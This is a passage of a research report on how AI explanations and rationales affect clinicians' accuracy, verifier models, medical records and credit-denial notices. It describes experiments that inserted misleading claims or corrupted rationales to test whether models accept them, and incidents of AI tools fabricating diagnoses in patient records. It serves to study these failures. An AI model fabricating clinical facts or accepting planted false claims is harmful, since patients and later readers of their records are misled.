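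Accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, readers with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. If the text was relatively sound, they were also 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than when they had no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, readers did 6.6 points better with text than with heat maps.

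Written explanations worked mainly by persuading readers to agree with the system. Readers agreed with it 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written explanation, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The extra agreement helped them when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Whether the explanation was correct also mattered less for text than for heat maps. When a heat map's quality did not match that of the advice, readers' accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When the two did match, text and a heat map together improved accuracy, by 4.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 6.3 according to another. That improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not.

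The readers' opinions did not match these results. On average they ranked the text system first and the heat-map system last, and they judged the heat-map system to be 17% less accurate than the text system. They took about 43 seconds per image with text and 36 without an explanation, but spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones. Readers who were checking the reasons would probably have spent longer on the incorrect ones.

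Everyone in this experiment had advice when reading the X-rays, so it measures the effect of explanations but not of recommendations. Its largest explanation effects are around 10 points. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, accuracy was between 37 and 60 points lower when the suggested rating was wrong. The tasks and readers differ too much for an exact ratio, but the drop from wrong ratings is much larger than the explanation effects.

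### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues included a group that had no AI. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images of each. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and made 2,020 assessments in total.

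The study compared four groups of radiologists. One group of 24 worked without AI. Another 24 saw GPT-4's standard output, a single diagnosis with a brief rationale or none. A third group of 30 saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The remaining 23 saw a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

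Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The standard output, a diagnosis with little explanation, added 5.0 points and the list of five added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. These figures seem to support the view that reasons matter as much as recommendations, since detailed reasoning added 7.2 points more than the standard output.

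However, the groups did not see the same diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 with the standard output. One more correct diagnosis in 20 can raise readers' accuracy by up to five points if those who would have missed it follow the advice. The gap between the two formats fell to 2.5 points after the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the outputs and answers.

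A separate analysis bears more directly on what clinicians respond to. It measures how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the system's, grouped by whether the system's diagnosis and explanation were correct. For the list of five diagnoses, a match means agreement with the first.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
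|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

With step-by-step explanations, readers followed a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the explanation was right and 94.0% when it was wrong. When both were wrong, they followed the diagnosis only 30.4% of the time. An error in the explanation unexpectedly raised the rate by 3 points, while an error in the diagnosis lowered it by 64. If reasons and recommendations had equal influence, wrong explanations should have made readers much less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. The pattern was similar with the standard output, where the differences were 6 to 9 points for the explanation and 51 to 65 for the diagnosis.

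The list of five does not fit this pattern. Errors in its explanations made a difference of 13 to 17 points. Errors in the diagnosis made a difference of 24 points when the explanation was right. When the explanation was wrong, readers followed wrong diagnoses slightly more often than right ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so readers stop looking for a sixth. In this format, the explanation's correctness mattered about as much as the diagnosis's, but mostly because readers accepted so many wrong diagnoses.

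### How much weight the radiology result can bear

The 64-point difference overstates the influence of the recommendation, because a skilled radiologist who ignored the system would still match most of its right diagnoses and few of its wrong ones. In a subset of cases that the researchers analysed separately, radiologists without AI were right 77.6% of the time. Much of the difference may therefore come from the radiologists' own reading of the scans.

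Spitzer and colleagues also used whatever explanations GPT-4 produced instead of assigning correct and incorrect ones at random, so the two kinds of explanation came with different cases. The cases with a right diagnosis and a wrong explanation may have been easy enough for a radiologist to diagnose without the explanation. To rule this out, the researchers would have to write a correct and an incorrect explanation for the same diagnosis of the same patient, and show each version to different readers.

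Each cell of the table contains few cases, so one unusual scan could noticeably change any of the percentages. The step-by-step percentages, for example, fit eight cases with both parts right, eight with only the diagnosis right and four with both wrong. The model was a February 2024 version of GPT-4, and current models are far better. They make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, and readers who rarely see one may check less.

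Step-by-step explanations also lost their advantage in the subset where all three formats were equally correct. Accuracy there was 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and the researchers note that the subset excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Even so, the main result could be partly due to better diagnoses rather than better explanations.

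Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations did follow far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list of five. But the comparison with the standard output doesn't support the conclusion. Radiologists who saw almost no reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those who saw detailed reasoning.

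Clinicians who override a wrong diagnosis also don't necessarily find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. It was right in 80% of the step-by-step cases, and the radiologists matched about 92% of those correct diagnoses. For their overall accuracy to stay below 80%, they must have given the right diagnosis in less than a third of the cases where the model was wrong. Most of their overrides must therefore have replaced a wrong diagnosis with another wrong or incomplete one.

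### Can both experiments be right?

The two experiments' results seem to conflict, because text encouraged overreliance in one and step-by-step text gave the best accuracy in the other. This may be partly because Kayser and colleagues chose readers with basic competence, while Spitzer and colleagues recruited practising radiologists. In a review of 45 studies, Jackson and colleagues found two in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. The tasks also differed. A reader asked whether pneumonia is present can simply accept the suggestion, but a reader who has to type a diagnosis must at least consider what to call it.

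The step-by-step format also never paired a wrong diagnosis with a sound explanation, the combination that did the most harm in the X-ray experiment. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning to lead to its diagnosis, so when the diagnosis was wrong, the explanation was wrong too. The other two formats did produce this combination, but readers using them followed a wrong diagnosis less often when the explanation was right than when it was wrong. This contradicts Kayser and colleagues' finding, but it is based on only a handful of cases.

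For the FDA's exemption, the test that matters is whether readers can reject wrong advice. In both experiments, they were no better at this with a written explanation alone than with little or no explanation. In the X-ray study, they did improve when the text came with a heat map whose quality matched the advice. Readers can compare a heat map with the image itself. If it highlights the heart when the text describes a shadow at the base of the lung, they can see that something is wrong.

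### What reviews of explanations and trust have found

Jackson and colleagues found no consistent benefit from explanations. Explanations improved clinicians' performance in five of the 13 studies that measured it, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. By contrast, wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten studies. The effect of a wrong recommendation is much more predictable than that of an explanation, although these counts do not show the size of either effect.

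Results on trust were just as mixed. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or similar attitudes in four of ten studies, reduced them in three and had no effect in three. In two studies, trust fell when the system explained incorrect advice, which was the right response. But in three studies, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the advice was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept it. A hospital that aims only to increase trust in its system could therefore lead its doctors to accept more incorrect advice.

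Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. Jackson and colleagues compare local explanations, which concern the patient at hand, with global ones, which describe the model's design and overall performance. Local explanations improved performance more in one study and produced more agreement with the AI in another. The FDA asks for both kinds of information in its guidance, but a doctor cannot tell from a description of how developers validated a model whether its advice about this patient is wrong.

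The review has limits for this report. It covers research up to May 2025, and only three of its 45 studies used large language models. Twelve used simulated AI, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Most of the studies concerned images, where a doctor can check the system's statement against the image itself. Checking a written argument about which drug to give may require a different skill.

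Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a system that can explain itself at length. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to reasons therefore does not guarantee that clinicians will follow a good recommendation.

### Better decisions without better detection of errors

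An experiment from November 2026 shows how explanations can improve decisions without helping people find mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. They had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and specifications, and the researchers selected listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation.

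Explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not raise the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. In the terms of the formula above, a rose by 4.7 points and b by 2.3, which gives

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points

of extra accuracy, in line with the reported gain. The improvement came from following a mostly reliable system more often. For a system that was right less than a third of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced accuracy. The small rise in b was not statistically significant, and the researchers could not detect any difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice.

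The researchers also varied how much of the supporting assessment participants saw. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw GPT-5.1's assessments from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The extra detail made participants follow correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and override wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect arose when the two assessments agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation and made no use of disagreement, although the overall advice was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

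A clinical system could produce the same effect by reporting that the X-ray and the blood tests both support admission. A doctor would reasonably treat these as two independent pieces of evidence, although one model may have read both. Whether doctors would respond like car buyers is uncertain. Doctors have professional knowledge and are accountable for the result, but they have less time for each decision than a volunteer who must look at every listing for at least 20 seconds.

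### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about case difficulty by writing wrong advice themselves. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* by Hudes describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which researchers did this with 225 physicians, using written cases in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions. Physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was steered towards harm, compared with 2.0% when it was not. Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

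The experiment varied the advice. Hudes does not say whether the reasons changed with it, and this affects what the 47-point difference means. In the notation used earlier, with r′ and e′ for the steered recommendation and its reasons, a trial that changes both measures

Y(r′, e′) − Y(r, e) = [Y(r′, e) − Y(r, e)] + [Y(r′, e′) − Y(r′, e)]

The first bracket is the effect of the harmful recommendation with the old reasons, and the second is the further effect of replacing those reasons with ones that support it. The total could be the same whether the recommendation accounts for all of it or only half. If the physicians saw reasons, the researchers probably had to change them, because an argument for the safe treatment would have revealed that the recommendation was harmful. The preprint is strong evidence that physicians are vulnerable to bad advice, but it can't show whether they responded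 to the recommendation, the reasons or both.

A smaller trial has the same limitation. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into those suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, and the group with errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite having been trained in how these systems fail.

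A wrong AI output can also change how physicians interpret the evidence they see afterwards. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated simulated patients with an effective drug after an AI had wrongly classified some of them as highly sensitive to it. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Their attitudes to AI and their views of its reliability made no difference. The extra doses may have helped sustain the error, because a group given more of an effective drug will show more recoveries, which then seem to confirm the classification.

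Physicians do not always follow poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with one of three types of advice, which differed in how much room they left for the physicians' own reasoning.

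Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. They therefore corrected many of the system's mistakes, probably using their own knowledge of sepsis, because a simple recommendation gave them little else to review. Physicians given less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions. This difference of 13 percentage points between the two forms of advice is larger than most of the explanation effects in the imaging studies.

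## How does an error in a rationale reach later readers and systems?

The physicians in these experiments read the advice first-hand and had the case in front of them. People and programs that use the advice later often have less information to check it against. An error in a rationale can reach them when another AI system reads the rationale as input, when a person copies it into a record, or when someone making a later decision treats a cited fact as established. The false respiratory rate in the pneumonia example reached the ward through the admission note, and a second program could also use it to set how often nurses check the patient.

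### When another model reads the rationale

Many AI systems split a task between several calls to a model. One call finds relevant documents, another proposes an answer and gives a rationale for it, and a third, the verifier, checks whether the documents support the answer. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how the rationale affects the verifier by varying it while keeping the documents and the proposed answer fixed.

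The experiment used 400 general-knowledge questions that require facts from several passages: 200 from MuSiQue, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers and rationales and also acted as the verifier. It checked each question under five conditions: with no rationale, with the original rationale, with a reworded version that kept the same facts, and with two corrupted versions. One corrupted version replaced a key name, date, place or relation with an incompatible one, and the other pointed to a different plausible answer. In one corrupted rationale, Fiorello La Guardia had been mayor of Chicago instead of New York.

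Each time, the verifier returned a final answer and a verdict on whether the output was supported. Zhang and Wu compared both with what it returned for the original rationale:

Answer sensitivity(c) = (1/n) × Σ 1[Aᵢ(c) ≠ Aᵢ(r)]

Support sensitivity(c) = (1/n) × Σ 1[Sᵢ(c) ≠ Sᵢ(r)]

Coupling(c) = P(answer changed | verdict changed)

Here n is the number of questions, r is the original rationale and c is another condition. Aᵢ and Sᵢ are the answer and the verdict on question i, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Answer sensitivity is the share of answers that changed, and support sensitivity is the share of verdicts that changed. Coupling is the share of changed verdicts for which the answer also changed.

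| Questions | Rationale | Judged supported | Verdict changed | Answer changed | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Reworded | 84.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| MuSiQue | Fact swapped | 46.5% | 41.0% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| MuSiQue | Points to another answer | 45.0% | 42.5% | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| HotpotQA | Reworded | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA | Fact swapped | 66.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
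| HotpotQA | Points to another answer | 65.0% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| 2Wiki | Reworded | 93.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2Wiki | Fact swapped | 42.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 2Wiki | Points to another answer | 48.0% | 51.0% | 30.0% | 35.3% |

Corrupted rationales changed the verdict in 34–55% of cases, but the answer stayed the same in 64.7–97.1% of those cases. When Zhang and Wu swapped a fact in the HotpotQA rationales, for instance, 34 verdicts changed, and the answer changed in only one of those cases.

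Chance explains little of this, since the verdict changed on only six of the 400 questions when Zhang and Wu reran the original versions. Bolla and Deb Purkayastha's deletion test had no such baseline. The wording of the main prompt explains more, because it told the verifier to check whether the rationale was consistent with the evidence. Without that instruction, corrupted rationales changed 10–22% of verdicts. Harmless rewording changed 0–4% of verdicts across the two prompts.

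Accuracy with the original rationales differed by at most one percentage point from accuracy with no rationale, but the rationales still affected individual verdicts. On MuSiQue, removing the rationale changed 28 of 200 verdicts, 15 in one direction and 13 in the other, so the overall share of supported outputs barely changed.

### Proper rejections and two kinds of failure

When the rationale was corrupted, nearly all the verdicts that changed went from "supported" to "unsupported". If the verifier is meant to approve the answer and its reasons together, those rejections are correct, and the unchanged verdicts are the worrying ones. Across the 400 questions, the verifier still accepted about half of the outputs with a corrupted rationale.

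Zhang and Wu call this failure corruption overtrust. In one example, the rationale incorrectly placed a record company's headquarters in New York City instead of Santa Monica, and the verifier accepted the output because the answer was still correct. The opposite failure, a correct-answer penalty, occurs when the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its rationale, as it did when a rationale wrongly identified La Guardia as mayor of Chicago. In a hospital, overtrust would let a false respiratory rate reach the next reader, while a correct-answer penalty could delay a needed admission.

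People checked a sample of 48 corrupted rationales and found that the corruption was genuine in 42. The verifier accepted 16 of these 42. In another 13, it rejected a correct answer because of the corruption. In the remaining 13, the corruption also affected whether the answer was correct, or rejection was appropriate. In a separate audit, a person who could not see the verifier's verdicts judged 50 outputs. The auditor agreed with 19 of 20 rejections, but judged nine of the ten corrupted outputs that the verifier had accepted to be unsupported or unclear.

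Zhang and Wu picked the 50 outputs to include many problem cases, so the audit doesn't show how common the failures are. It does suggest that a careful human reader would also reject a correct answer with a false rationale. The rejection becomes a mistake when a later step takes it to mean the answer is wrong. The verifier could often tell the difference when the researchers asked for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale.

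Rationales also contain errors that nobody planted. Zhang and Wu examined 100 unaltered rationales and classed 11 as unfaithful, meaning that they were inconsistent with the evidence or answer, not that they misreported how the model worked. Eight of the 11 came from the 34 MuSiQue rationales, which often require longer chains of facts. If the verifier missed half of these errors, as it did with the planted ones, five or six outputs in 100 would pass with a faulty rationale. This estimate is crude because natural errors may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones.

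### Other verifiers and medical questions

The effect of a false rationale depends on which model reads it. On the HotpotQA questions, corrupting the rationale changed 75–77% of verdicts from a Qwen model and 28% from Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 2–8% from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Zhang and Wu suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may check the answer against the documents and largely disregard the rationale. This protects its judgement of the answer, but it can also leave a false rationale unreported.

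General-knowledge questions may understate how much corrupted rationales affect answers, because the verifier had the documents and could often find the answer there regardless of the rationale. In a smaller test with SciFact, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a scientific claim, corrupted rationales changed the final label in 34–45% of cases. Checking whether a patient's chart supports admission is more like the SciFact task than like answering a general-knowledge question. However, the experiment involved no patients or clinicians, so it can't show how often a medical system would make these mistakes.

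A medical experiment found larger effects on answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare assertion. The rates were 63% and 73% for a small DeepSeek model, and 43% and 62% for an open model from OpenAI.

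The assertion roughly stands in for a recommendation, and the claim for its supporting evidence. The assertion had more influence than the claim on all three reader models. The claim had more than half as much influence as the assertion on the two open models, but less than half as much on GPT-5.4.

The assertion was also harder to trace afterwards than the false claims. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses did not mention the assertion, and 61% of those had adopted the wrong answer. The next reader would then see a wrong answer with no sign of its source. About half of GPT-5.4's responses did not mention the false claims, but only 2% of those had adopted the wrong answer.

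### An invented diagnosis in a patient's record

A case in London shows how false facts can enter a record and lead to further action. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025, in *Fortune*) reports that a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, a standard annual check for people with diabetes, although he had never been diagnosed with the disease. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his notes together. The man then requested his full record and found that the diagnosis came from a summary labelled as written by Annie, an AI tool made by the company Anima Health.

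The summary appeared in his record around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It left out the tonsillitis and listed his symptoms as chest pain and shortness of breath, likely due to angina. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several medications with doses. The document it summarised supposedly came from "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a member of staff who summarises medical documents had noticed the mistake and begun correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions. A month earlier, in a statement about its AI scribe, Anima (2025) had described software that can write directly into GP practices'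 record systems.

Noble's account explains how the invented summary got into the record, but not why the tool produced it. It also shows that noticing an error is not enough to stop it. An NHS employee told Nolan that such human mistakes are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

Nolan presumes that the false summary led to the invitation, but cites no document showing that it did. If that is right, the screening service treated a suggested diagnosis as an established one. The nurse was in a better position to catch the mistake because the patient was there to deny the diagnosis.

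Annie produced a summary with suggested codes, not a rationale for a recommendation, so the case is evidence about false facts in general. A rationale could lead to the same kind of mistake if someone pasted it into a record. The case also can't be used to estimate a rate of error or harm, because the report doesn't establish how many summaries the tool had produced or how many were wrong.

Other patients have found false diagnoses in their notes. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a warning from Healthwatch England, which represents patients. In one case, a scan had found no demyelination, a form of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but an AI tool recorded that the patient had it. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 AI scribes are in use and none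 is regulated as a medical device. These reports show that serious errors occur, but they don't establish how often.

### How many errors get past the reviewer?

Some of the best figures on errors come from studies of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes by listening to consultations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at a California health system to assess drafts of their own notes. Of 356 drafts, 11.5% contained invented information and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One of the serious errors was a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

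The physicians found these errors, so the figures describe the drafts and not the final records. Editing data showed that physicians left 14.9% of a larger set of 960 notes unchanged. Some of those notes may have contained mistakes, but many probably needed no correction, since 68% of the assessed drafts raised no concerns.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or invented consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described a rash under "physical examination". A later doctor would mistake the patient's own description for a clinician's observation and might give it more weight.

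The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. When Fox and colleagues had one model review the same sample of possible errors under strict and then lenient instructions, it confirmed 9.3% and 79.0% of them, respectively. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers applied the same standard.

Human review removes many errors. It reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 encounters, clinicians often changed the orders, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses in AI drafts.

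Reviewers did worse in an experiment with planted errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

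The errors that remain after review may be the less visible ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Failures to escalate a patient's care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used, but that difference amounts to only one or two of 132 messages. Omissions could plausibly survive review because a reader has to notice something that is not on the page.

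All these studies stop around the time a clinician signs the note or sends the message. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) want researchers to follow errors further, into referrals, orders, registries and AI summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care.

### What later AI summaries repeat

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) measured one step of that process in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions and had a model reword one passage in each. They then made a second copy of each record and added a diagnosis to the same passage, worded as a possibility, that they had not found elsewhere in the record. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each copy. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the second copy but not the first.

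The main model tested carried forward 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records carried forward the largest share of added diagnoses. This makes sense because the models were instructed to write only from the notes and preserve any uncertainty, so a summary that accurately reflects a record will also include its errors.

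In each test, at most 0.6% of the summaries presented the added possible diagnosis as confirmed. This is evidence that a single AI summary will rarely make a suspected diagnosis appear confirmed, though a form that allows only "yes" or "no" for diabetes could still do so.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had deliberately chosen diagnoses that reached the summary for half the sample, so seven in 14 does not estimate how often unsupported diagnoses do so. Standard measures of summary quality did not reveal the problem.

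What happens over several steps depends on what each model reads. Suppose every summary repeats an error with probability q. If each model reads only the previous summary, the error survives k steps with probability qᵏ, which is 1.5% for three steps when q is 0.246. But if each model reads the whole record, the original error is there every time. The probability that at least one of k summaries repeats it is then

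1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

or 57% for three summaries. Both figures assume that every error is equally likely to be repeated and that the summaries are independent. In reality some errors are more conspicuous than others, which would bring the two figures closer together. Even so, an error that would probably disappear in a chain of summaries can keep coming back from a permanent record.

### When a false fact looks established

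An error can also become more convincing as it spreads. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five medical consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. One AI scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. In one consultation, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter left out the black stools. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools. A later doctor could take that as evidence against internal bleeding, although the patient never heard that part of the question. The study is small, and the scribes sometimes recovered what the interpreter had left out.

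Language models are more likely to accept a false statement when it appears in a medical record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how Omar and colleagues inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries. One of these recommendations advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted almost 47% of the false statements in hospital notes, compared with 9% of those in Reddit posts. The statements also differed in content, since the Reddit posts contained common health myths that the models may already have learned to identify as false.

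Linzmayer and Elhadad separated the two more cleanly by varying the supposed source of an assertion. Assertions attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while those attributed to a patient raised it by only four. Discounting the patient's assertions was correct in that test because they were false, but in the London case the patient was right and the record was false. The experiment did not test whether a model would accept the word of a patient who contradicted the record.

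## What happens when a lender's or benefit agency's stated reasons are wrong or incomplete?

Someone refused a loan is less able to spot an error than the nurse who doubted the diabetes diagnosis, because the nurse could ask the patient, while the applicant usually sees neither the lender's rules nor the data behind the decision. The applicant therefore depends on the stated reasons to find out whether the lender made a mistake, or what to change before applying again.

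### The adverse action notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to prohibit discrimination in lending and amended it in 1976 to require written reasons, according to a court ruling on Justia. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and every refused applicant is entitled to a statement of reasons, according to the official text on GovInfo. The statement is adequate only if it contains the specific reasons for the refusal, according to the copy on OpenJurist.

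The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets Regulation B, which turns the Act into detailed rules. A lender can list its reasons in the notice or offer to supply them if the applicant asks within 60 days. As Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

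The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for its decision. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. If a fact such as a past bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. The commentary sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

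The law therefore requires faithful reasons, meaning the ones the lender actually used, rather than plausible substitutes. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a sample notice with a checklist of common reasons, but in the accompanying notes, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the CFPB warns that ticking a listed reason does not satisfy the duty if the lender used a different factor. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also read both the regulation and the purposes of the Act as requiring faithful reasons, though researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

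The car-finance company GMAC refused an applicant named Fischl because his "credit references are insufficient". He argued that this phrase hid the actual grounds, which were his short credit history and the size of the loan he wanted given his existing debts. An appeals court agreed with him in a 1983 ruling, available on Justia. The case shows why specific reasons matter, because Fischl could not have known from GMAC's letter alone to ask for a smaller loan.

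Applicants can use an accurate notice in several ways. An applicant who reads "delinquent credit obligations" but has never missed a payment can look for the error in her credit file. One who suspects discrimination can compare her reasons with those given to other people. Any applicant can try to fix the stated problem and apply again.

A refused borrower's right to see the supporting evidence is weaker, and depends partly on where the lender got it. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from outside their own files and the application. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the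 data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

### What the notice can leave out

The commentary also does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short, or by how much.

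Lenders that use a scoring system may also choose how to select the principal reasons, and the CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for her debts and 10 for her credit history. People who only just passed average 40 and 35, so by the first method she falls further short on credit history (25 points) than on debts (20). All applicants average 60 and 45, so by the second she falls further short on debts (40 points) than on credit history (35). Two lenders with identical scoring systems could therefore put different reasons first, and both would comply. If each lists four reasons, both factors will probably appear, but the order may affect which one she tackles first.

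### Do the CFPB's circulars on algorithms still stand?

In 2022 the CFPB published Circular 2022-03 on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, lenders that used AI still had to disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal and could not use the technology as an excuse not to. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

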